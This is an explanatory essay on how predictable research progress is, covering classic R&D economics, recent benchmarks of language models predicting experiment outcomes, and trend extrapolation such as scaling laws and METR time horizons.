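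Running approaches in parallel looks wasteful but can be cheaper. Scherer sets out an example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that a prototype will turn out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is

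10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million,

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%. The expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months, so the second prototype more than pays for itself. More prototypes save further time, but at a higher cost.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of testing designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype, abandon it if it is poor and build another, up to three in all. That would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but would take 65.7 months. Parallel work is faster, so the case for it depends on how much an early result is worth. According to an abstract of Nelson (1959) in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, that case is clearest when the technical advance is large, there is real doubt about which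 approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

When several rival approaches are being tried, it is easier to forecast that at least one will succeed, even though nobody can say which one. If five independent approaches each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83%. The chance is lower if the approaches share an assumption that could be wrong, because then they can all fail together.

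### Inventions whose uses nobody foresaw

Even after an experiment has worked, people may not know what the result is useful for. Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* is mainly about this later uncertainty, and one of its examples is the laser. Einstein had worked out the underlying physics in 1916, and physicists built working devices more than four decades later. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused even to apply for a patent. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled them explaining that light waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little to do with the company's business.

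The lawyers were right about the telephone system they knew. The laser became important to it only in combination with optical fibre, a separate technology developed by others, which the lawyers would have had to foresee to recognise the laser's value. In 1966, the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, in use from 1988, could carry 40,000, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

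Rosenberg prefers to call this ignorance rather than uncertainty, because people in the lawyers' position have no probabilities that are even slightly informative. This is close to what Knight meant by uncertainty, as opposed to risk. Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he deliberately chose many of the century's most important inventions, so his account was bound to include many spectacular misjudgements. He does not count the inventions that people used much as they had expected. His examples are good evidence that experts can miss very large effects, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens.

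The laser's history is another reason to forecast AI's economic effects separately from its abilities, because those effects may depend on inventions nobody has made yet.

### Why long shots can come first

Scherer's air force can test designs one after another, but the order matters when the designs differ in cost and chance of success. Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a cost to open and a prize inside. She knows the odds for each box but not its contents. She may open as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps only the best prize. A company looking for a cheaper way to make one product is in a similar position, because it will use only the best method it develops.

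Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the guaranteed sum that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and opening the box with that sum to fall back on. Suppose a box costs c to open and has a chance p of holding a prize v, and is otherwise empty. Ignoring any delay, its reservation price z satisfies

z = −c + p × v + (1 − p) × z

The left side is what she gets by accepting the sum. On the right, she pays c, wins v with probability p, and otherwise falls back on z. Rearranging gives

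z = v − c/p

The term c/p is the average cost of one success if a researcher could repeat the attempt until it worked. Weitzman proved that the best plan is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best prize found so far is worth more than the reservation price of every unopened box.

Take two projects, a fairly safe one, A, and a long shot, B:

| Project | Cost | Chance of success | Prize | Expected profit | Reservation price |
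|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 300 | 20 | 200 |

The searcher should try B first, even though A has twice the expected profit. If she starts with A, she will always pay to try B as well, because B's reservation price of 200 is higher than the 100 she could win from A. If she starts with B, she wins 300 one time in ten and can skip A, which saves her 10. Her average profit is 56 if she starts with B and 55 if she starts with A.

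The gain from starting with the long shot is small, as it is in Weitzman's own example, where starting with the long shot is worth 56.3 and starting with the safe project 55.9. The long shot comes first there even though the safe project is cheaper and quicker and has the higher expected reward. The principle applies more widely, because a failure costs only the price of the attempt and leaves the other options available, while a large success ends the search. A project's place in the order therefore depends on its cost and its chance of a large reward, not on how bad its disappointing outcomes are. If two success-or-failure projects have the same expected profit, the one with the lower chance of success should come first.

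A field that follows this rule will spend much of its effort on projects that fail, and its progress will be uneven even if its researchers are always equally skilled and hard-working. Suppose a laboratory tries one project like B every month, each on a different problem. Over a year it has a 28% chance of no successes, a 38% chance of one and a 34% chance of two or more. An outside observer might mistake a year with no successes for stagnation and a year with two for acceleration, although the laboratory had not changed.

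Weitzman lists several limits. A searcher who can make only one attempt should choose A. If projects earn money before the search ends, it may be better to begin with a cheap, safe one. This probably matters for AI companies, which can sell each improved model while they look for the next. It also fits Rosenberg's report that about 80% of industrial research spending in the United States went on improving existing products. Weitzman's model leaves out parallel work and the option of abandoning a project halfway, and it assumes that success in one project reveals nothing about the others. He thought it plausible that a project whose result would reveal something about others should come earlier.

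The formula also needs p and v, and the evidence from Nelson and Rosenberg suggests that people often know neither. An error in p matters most for projects that are unlikely to succeed. If B's real chance of success is 0.04 instead of 0.1, its reservation price falls from 200 to 50, below A's. Two sensible research directors may therefore rank the same projects in opposite orders. Other researchers have tried to measure how well researchers can estimate such chances.

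### Can theory replace trying?

Engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge, so they do not need to build many bridges to find one that stands. If AI researchers had a good enough theory, perhaps they could also calculate which methods would work and skip most of the experiments.

In some fields, people can predict results before doing the work. Nelson borrows Conant's "degree of empiricism", the extent to which people cannot predict the results of experiments they have not tried. It was low for the contact process, a way of making sulphuric acid, because chemists could work out on paper what would happen under different conditions and so needed few trials. At the other extreme, Charles Goodyear had to improve rubber by trial and error. Theory therefore reduces the number of trials, which Nelson describes as lowering the cost of invention.

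A plausible theory can also lead to a wrong prediction. In the early days of radio, scientists wondered how signals could cross the Atlantic despite the curve of the Earth. Lord Rayleigh, an English physicist, suggested that the waves bent around it. If so, long waves should travel furthest and short waves should be useful only nearby. After the First World War, the law therefore reserved the long waves for commercial stations and left the short ones to amateurs. As their equipment improved, the amateurs began to reach further than the commercial stations. Scientists then looked for another explanation and found that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects short waves back to Earth. They learned that the earlier theory was incomplete only because people had tried short waves over long distances.

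Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, has much less theory to draw on than chemistry. A deep-learning system is a network of up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is hard to calculate, partly because much of what the network learns comes from data such as human writing, and nobody has equations for human writing as chemists have for reactions. The design choices also interact, so a change that helps one network may do nothing for another. Finally, developers train language models mainly to predict text, while forecasters want to know whether the models can do something else, such as prove a theorem.

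Researchers can't rely on older theory to predict how well a neural network will perform. Statisticians traditionally expected a model flexible enough to fit almost any data to do badly on new cases. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that standard image-recognition networks could memorise randomly assigned labels for pictures. The same kinds of network do well on new pictures when trained with real labels, so measuring how much a network can memorise doesn't show how well it will perform.

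Researchers often find that a method works before they know why. Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales the signals passing through a network and makes training faster. They thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. In 2018, when the method was already widely used, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made those inputs unstable again, and the networks still trained about as well. Nelson quotes a similar account of aircraft fuels before the Second World War, whose developers found out what happened with "very little increase in knowledge of why things happen".

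The main exceptions are scaling laws, formulas that link a model's error to its size, data and training compute. They can predict the error of a larger model quite closely, but researchers found them by fitting curves to the results of many training runs, not by deriving them from a theory of how networks learn. They predict average error, and researchers usually still have to train a model with a new training method to learn whether it helps.

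## How well can researchers and AI models predict which ideas will work?

Weitzman's search rule needs estimates of each project's chance of success and the size of its reward. Since 2025, several groups have measured how good such estimates are in AI research. They ask a predictor to guess the hidden results of experiments, then compare its guesses with the actual results. Most of the predictors are language models, because AI systems can now propose experiments far faster than anyone can run them, and laboratories that use these systems have to choose which ones to run.

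### Choosing between two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple kind of prediction. The predictor reads descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its developers' rules, and says which one did better. Each pair of ideas came from a single paper at a leading AI conference, which had tested both under the same conditions on at least three benchmarks. The winner was the idea that did better on most of them. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

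For comparison with humans, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five specialists in each of five topics predicted the winners of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts may have had some real skill. But they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce. Each expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the scores raises the accuracy to 60%, but if five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the best of them would get about six right on average, or two-thirds.

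Language models without special training did little better. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning models scored about the same or slightly more. The researchers marked models more strictly than people, counting a model's answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. Random guessing would have scored 25% under this rule, so "near chance" may slightly understate how well these models did.

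The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs labeled with their winners, and added a tool for searching earlier papers. This system scored 77% on the full test set. On the experts' 45 pairs, it got 29 right (64.4%), while the experts got 22. The same training raised GPT-3.5, an older model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar benefit from 11,488 pairs taken from 724 public rankings. After training on past outcomes, models with 8 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, beat the leading general models.

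### Ideas that nobody published

Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one, so a system could do well on conference papers just by recognising which idea each paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as how specialised an idea sounded. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. Shortcuts therefore seem to account for some of the system's success but not most of it.

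A test on unpublished work is more convincing, though small. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from NLP researchers. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. They excluded ties and had the prediction system judge whether each of the remaining 33 ideas beat its baseline. It was right 21 times, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

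*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) dealt with selection differently, by having an AI system attempt every idea, including the ones that looked worst. Six leading models read seven recent NLP papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for success and forecast whether the result would pass it. It also ranked its experiments. The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the experiment plans. Three AI judges chose the experiment they valued most, and the models' top-ranked experiments matched that choice more often than a random pick would. But Kanke could not show that the top-ranked experiments were better than the ones the models had written down first.

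This suggests that some of the accuracy on published pairs would disappear in a laboratory, where nobody has already filtered the ideas. It does not prove that ranking is useless, and the judges were themselves language models.

### Predicting the size of an effect

Laboratories also want to know how much an idea will help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* using eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The tasks included estimating taxi fares and identifying dog breeds from photographs. For each task, three AI models started from a middling solution, proposed changes and implemented them. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second predictive model and averaging its predictions with the first's, which cut the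 error from 0.432 to 0.361.

The process produced 288 ideas with measured outcomes, of which 269 were usable. Five models predicted the new score from the existing code, its score, the idea and the change to the code. The researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of outcomes on the same task, so that they could compare results across tasks as different as those involving taxi fares and dog breeds.

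| Predicting model | R-squared | Average gain from its top-ranked idea, as a share of the best idea's | Right about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 69% |

R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line relationship with the predictions accounts for. It is 0 if there is no such relationship and 1 if every point lies exactly on the line. It is the square of the correlation, r, so an R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7.

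The third column follows from the correlation if predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves. Measure each in standard deviations above its own average. An idea whose prediction is z above average will then turn out, on average, r × z above average. Among 20 ideas, the highest prediction is typically 1.87 standard deviations above average, and so is the best actual outcome. The idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first therefore achieves

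0.7 × 1.87 = 1.31

on average, which is 70% of 1.87. The number of ideas cancels out, so the share is always r.

The 70% measures gains relative to the average idea, not the existing solution. If the average idea worsens the score by half a standard deviation, the top-ranked idea improves it by 0.81 standard deviations and the best idea by 1.37, so the share falls to 59%. Real outcomes also don't quite follow a bell curve, because most ideas in the study changed the score very little.

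All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 tended to predict an improvement of about 1.2, and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, even one that uses the available evidence well, because the biggest successes usually depend partly on causes the forecaster could not see.

A laboratory would care more about how large a change turns out to be when a model predicts a large one. The published figures allow an estimate, because the slopes of the two fitted lines (predictions against outcomes, and outcomes against predictions) multiply to R². For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49 and the first slope was 0.61, so about 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.8 units of change happened on average for each unit it predicted. For the other models, the figure was between 0.6 and 0.75. By this measure, the models predicted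 changes that were too large. A laboratory that relied on them would get slightly smaller gains than predicted on average, though its greatest successes would still exceed the predictions.

Accuracy is probably lower elsewhere, for several reasons. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would make the score worse. This widened the range of outcomes and probably made them easier to tell apart than if every idea had aimed to help. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes. The competitions are old and public, so the models may remember what worked in them. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying abusive comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

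The models could not always tell whether their own ideas would raise or lower a score. GPT-6 Astra's attempts to improve a score succeeded 62% of the time and Kimi K3's 52%. On the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large values in the first stage of training, intending to lower the score. The score rose by one standard deviation, while Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of 1.29 standard deviations.

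### Research taste as saved compute

Researchers usually run an experiment, interpret it and design the next, rather than choosing a single idea from a list. Research taste is skill at this whole process, including choosing which problems are worth solving. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the parts that come after a problem is chosen.

Their benchmark has eight unpublished tasks that resemble small-scale AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI model being tested describes experiments in words, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. This keeps programming skill from being mistaken for research judgement. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a specialised Nvidia chip. The pair also gave the same budget and coding model to 24 human experts, including people who had recently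 worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, which implies that the expert would have matched its final result with about 7% of the computation. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

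Until December 2025, the multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months. After the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, it doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). If that rate continued, some forecasts of superhuman AI would move earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn used a statistical procedure to find the date of the break. On resampled data, the procedure gave the same date 48% of the time and usually the date of a nearby model release otherwise. They still found the faster rate when they removed the newest models or changed how they compared models with people. But the faster rate covers less than a year and is based on eight tasks, whose multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude.

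The quality of the models' final results showed no such break. Measured against the expert's result and ignoring the compute used, it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the experts. Both findings can be true because scores often rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly later, so matching a slightly better result may take an expert many more hours of computation. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the unit of measurement, although Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this effect by comparing each model with a reference close to its own level.

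The models' lead may also depend on how cleanly the tasks are set up. In four of the tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, as happens in real research when nobody has a perfect measure of success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The best human experts also handled noise better. They measured early on how much a result varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

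Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in the models' work. They had an AI model with access to the literature sort 540 final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contained a part that did not exist in the literature. None of these was classed as invented, nor was any human submission or any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Forty hours on one chip may favour careful combinations of known methods, so the result is only weak evidence that models cannot invent. It does mean that the fast trend describes progress in optimisation.

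### What past experiments add

Jaffe and Sherburn also took 1,173 experiments from their runs and asked models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They measured the error relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so an error of 1 means that the prediction missed by as much as scores usually moved. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an error of 0.608.

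No predictor could reduce its error to zero, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values, and the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time. The researchers repeated 24 experiments nine times each and calculated that even someone who knew every experiment's true average would have an error of 0.211. The true minimum is higher, because they did not measure the variation from the coding model carrying out the same instructions in different ways. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they could not estimate this minimum, and their best model, with an R² of 0.49, may have been closer to the best achievable score than it appears.

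The best models have closed about half the gap between an error of 0.608 and one of 0.211. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models will close 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continues. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, with no sudden improvement to match the break in research taste, so better prediction of scores probably does not explain that break.

The strongest evidence for improvement comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also partly answers the complaint that the tasks are small. The study used 2,653 experiments on training and running actual language models, which took 171,862 hours on H100 chips. It measured rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the ideas with the real order. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.506 with no records of earlier experiments and 0.774 with records from the same setting.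 In a separate test, records from other settings raised the average from 0.628 to 0.729.

In one setting, the team compared 13 models with and without records of how similar changes had turned out. The weakest model with records did better (a correlation of 0.638) than the strongest without them (0.621). Making one model reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while giving it records raised it to 0.892. The models' main limitation had been a lack of information about past results.

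That information comes from running experiments. In the setting with the highest correlation, the model had the results of 320 experiments to help it predict 160 others. Such predictions let a laboratory learn more from each experiment, but someone has to run the first few hundred. They may also be less accurate under new conditions. The team tested a variant of Muon, a method of adjusting a network's numbers during training, on a small open-source model called Nanochat. A simple formula that looked up similar past experiments predicted an improvement, because such changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the decline almost exactly without any records of past experiments. The trained models were also small, with 100 to 190 million adjustable numbers in those trained from scratch, so the results don't show how well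 anyone can predict the effect of a change to a leading model.

### Whether and when an advance will happen

The tests so far used changes that somebody could try within hours or weeks. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers published advances across the sciences. Its benchmark, CUSP, includes 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026, taken from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, widely read AI papers, and AI benchmark rankings. Six models answered questions about events that happened after their training data ended.

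The models did best at choosing between possible approaches. Given a problem and four options, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly picked the one that later worked in 79.2% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it had to propose its own approach, its answers were detailed and plausible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the problem and its eventual solution.

All six models were near chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date, and none scored above 52.6%. This is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it sounds, because the researchers made the questions whose answer was "no" by altering real claims, for example by adding a condition that the paper did not meet, rather than by describing research that had failed. A typical question asked whether somebody would show, by December 2025, that a particular kind of drug strengthens morphine's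 pain relief in mice without also increasing its effects on breathing. The altered version said that the drug would not strengthen the pain relief. Telling such statements apart may depend as much on close reading as on foresight. On a sample of the events, GPT-5.4 got only about 60% right even when it could search the web with no date limit and might have found the published paper.

On a smaller set of 100 AI events, human participants answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model given the same background material. The participants answered after the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. The result is also weak evidence about current models.

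The models predicted that advances would come later than they did, with a median error ranging from four months for the least late model to 26 months for GPT-4o. Selection also explains part of this, because every event in the set had happened by March 2026, and a forecaster who did not know that would reasonably allow for later dates. But the models were also too late on one forecast made before the outcome was known. In April 2026, the researchers asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the computer-use benchmark, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. All the models gave dates after May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

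### One experiment and a whole field

Wu and colleagues limit their conclusions to single events and leave open whether the same weaknesses affect forecasts of whole fields. A little direct evidence on fields comes from *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a research community's papers up to a certain date and asked for up to five ideas that the community would pursue next. In 624 trials on 52 topics, the Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1, and the newer Qwen3.5 scored below it. Qwen2.5's forecasts were broader, which may have raised their scores, although Li and colleagues could not say by how much. A broad forecast can come true in more ways but is less useful for deciding what to work on next.

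A field's pace often depends less on which particular idea works than on how many ideas researchers can try, how much the ideas differ in value and how well researchers choose among them. In the bell-curve example, a laboratory that has 20 ideas and can test only one gains 1.31 standard deviations on average if it chooses as well as Opus 5.5, and 0.67 if it chooses as badly as Kimi K3. If it tests all 20 and keeps the best, it gains 1.87 without a predictor, but it has to run 20 experiments instead of one. Poor prediction therefore makes research slower and more expensive, but not impossible. A forecaster who knew the laboratory's budget and its skill at choosing could estimate its average progress fairly well without knowing which idea would work best.

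This reasoning fails when a field needs one particular advance, such as a method nobody has thought of yet. More attempts of the familiar kind may not produce it, and a forecaster has no list of 20 candidates to choose from. TasteVal's fast trend comes from tasks in which neither models nor people invented anything, so it is a poor guide to how soon such an advance would come.

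## Why are trend lines smooth when single experiments are not, and when do they break?

A field's average progress is easier to estimate than one laboratory's because it combines the results of many laboratories. This is the main reason charts of technical progress often show nearly straight lines even though most of the experiments behind them fail.

### How uneven research adds up to a steady line

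A laboratory that tries one project a month, each with a 10% chance of success, will average 1.2 successes a year, with a standard deviation of 1.04. A hundred such laboratories will average 120 successes a year between them, with a standard deviation of about 10, so their total will usually be within about 10% of the average. As with rival approaches to one problem, the total is this predictable only if the projects do not all depend on the same assumption.

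Charts also leave out failures, because researchers discard changes that make a model worse and plot only the best score so far. If the results of separate attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically 2.51 standard deviations above average, the best of 200 is 2.75 and the best of 400 is 2.97. Each doubling adds a little over 0.2, so if a field doubles its attempts every year, its best result will improve by a similar amount each year.

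The inputs to AI research have grown by a roughly constant percentage each year. Training compute, for example, has grown fivefold a year, though this growth depends on spending continuing to grow. Improvements also tend to multiply. A method that cuts a cost by 5% takes 5% off whatever cost remains after earlier methods, so progress is often close to a constant percentage a year. This appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

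Benchmarks smooth progress by averaging over tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit METR's measurements page, reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. AI can therefore become able to do a particular task fairly abruptly, but the average over a couple of hundred tasks rises gradually because different tasks become possible at different times.

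### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a general version of this idea on cost records for many kinds of product, including transistors, industrial chemicals and beer. Of the 66 technologies in their data, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They modelled each as a random walk with drift:

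y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost in a given year, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from that higher cost instead of from the old trend line.

To forecast, they took the latest cost and continued the average change of the last m years. The error has two sources. New shocks accumulate, and their variance grows in proportion to t, the number of years ahead. The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong, having estimated it from only m yearly changes, and that mistake compounds with every year ahead. The variance of the total error is proportional to

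t + t²/m

With m = 6, the value is 1 + 1/6 = 1.17 at one year and 6 + 36/6 = 12 at six years. The variance is 10.3 times as large at six years, so the typical error, its square root, is about 3.2 times as large. At six years, future shocks and the error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the variance. Beyond that, the drift error contributes more, so when a forecast extends further ahead than its data extend back, most of its uncertainty comes from estimating the trend.

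Farmer and Lafond checked this by making forecasts from each past year, using the five yearly changes before it, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A model that allowed for runs fitted well, but they had to set the strength of this effect to match the errors (0.63), while a weighted average of direct estimates gave only 0.25.

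Solar panels cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, with the price falling about 10% a year after 1980. Farmer and Lafond's corrected model gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The simple model, with the same drift and volatility, gives about 1%.

Their results support extrapolating trends, but with limits that matter for AI. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, so forecasts from a trend as steep as AI's should have wide error bars. Forecasts more than about a decade ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. They also selected the technologies with hindsight. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose two- or threefold in the United States, but a forecaster in 1960 would not have known to leave it out.

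### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are the most precise trend lines in AI, though they follow a model's size, data and compute instead of the date. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text it was trained on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict writing perfectly. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

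The language model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. The formula gives it an error of 1.94. Increasing both quantities tenfold takes about a hundred times as much compute and lowers the error to 1.81. Epoch AI researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern of steady, shrinking gains is well established. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final error from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute.

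A scaling law holds only for the training method it was fitted to. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a law which implied that developers with more compute should use most of it to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that developers should increase model size and training data about equally. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with a similar amount of compute. The earlier curves fit their own data well, but developers who followed them trained worse models than they could have.

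L also measures only how well the model predicts text, so a forecaster cannot use a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 to determine whether the model will be able to find a bug in a program.

### Did some abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including three-digit addition, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones scored much higher. They called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. This seemed to show that scaling laws could be smooth while the abilities people cared about appeared abruptly.

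Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right half the time gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per symbol the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. So as the model steadily gets better at each symbol, its test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit, most of the jumps they examined became smooth curves.

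This explains many of the charts but solves only part of the forecaster's problem. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer, so its usefulness to them jumps even if its skill improves smoothly. Some jumps also remain when models get partial credit. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that, even with smoother scoring, models began to do well on certain tasks once their training error fell below a particular level. A scaling law could help predict the next jump if researchers knew that level in advance, but so far they have found it by training models that pass it. Extrapolation can also fail because a trend reverses. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

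Abilities that no chart covers are harder to forecast. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* discusses a chart of benchmark scores over time. Someone looking at that chart in 2013 could have estimated speech-recognition scores for 2015, but could not have predicted from it that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table mentions neither programming nor mathematics.

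Erdil concludes that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do at a minimal level but badly underestimates progress on the rest. For those, he starts from the human brain, which shows that a learning method of a certain efficiency exists. He assumes that the computation needed to find such a method is equally likely to be any power of ten between what developers have already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and a ceiling of 10^45 based on evolution. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this in case the model is wrong, then says the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse method with more compute. His criticism of extrapolation is convincing, but his alternative depends heavily on the assumption that all the powers of ten are equally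 likely, which nobody can check against past cases.

### One set of measurements, three growth rates

METR's time horizons are the trend that AI forecasters use most. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced them, with colleagues at METR, and reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of 228 tasks and fitted the trend from three starting dates. After d days a horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of d divided by the doubling time, which gives these results for a model that starts at 16 hours:

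| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 197 days | 58 hours | 210 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 111 hours | 770 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 278 hours | 4,800 hours |

After one year, the slowest rate gives a horizon of about a week and a half of full-time work, and the fastest gives seven weeks. After two years, the range is five weeks to more than two working years. Each fit is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the one-year horizon anywhere between 77 and 170 hours.

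The choice of starting date has already affected real forecasts. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that her January forecast started from the long-run rate, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that she raised it to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 89-day rate would have given more than 100 hours, in line with her later revised guess.

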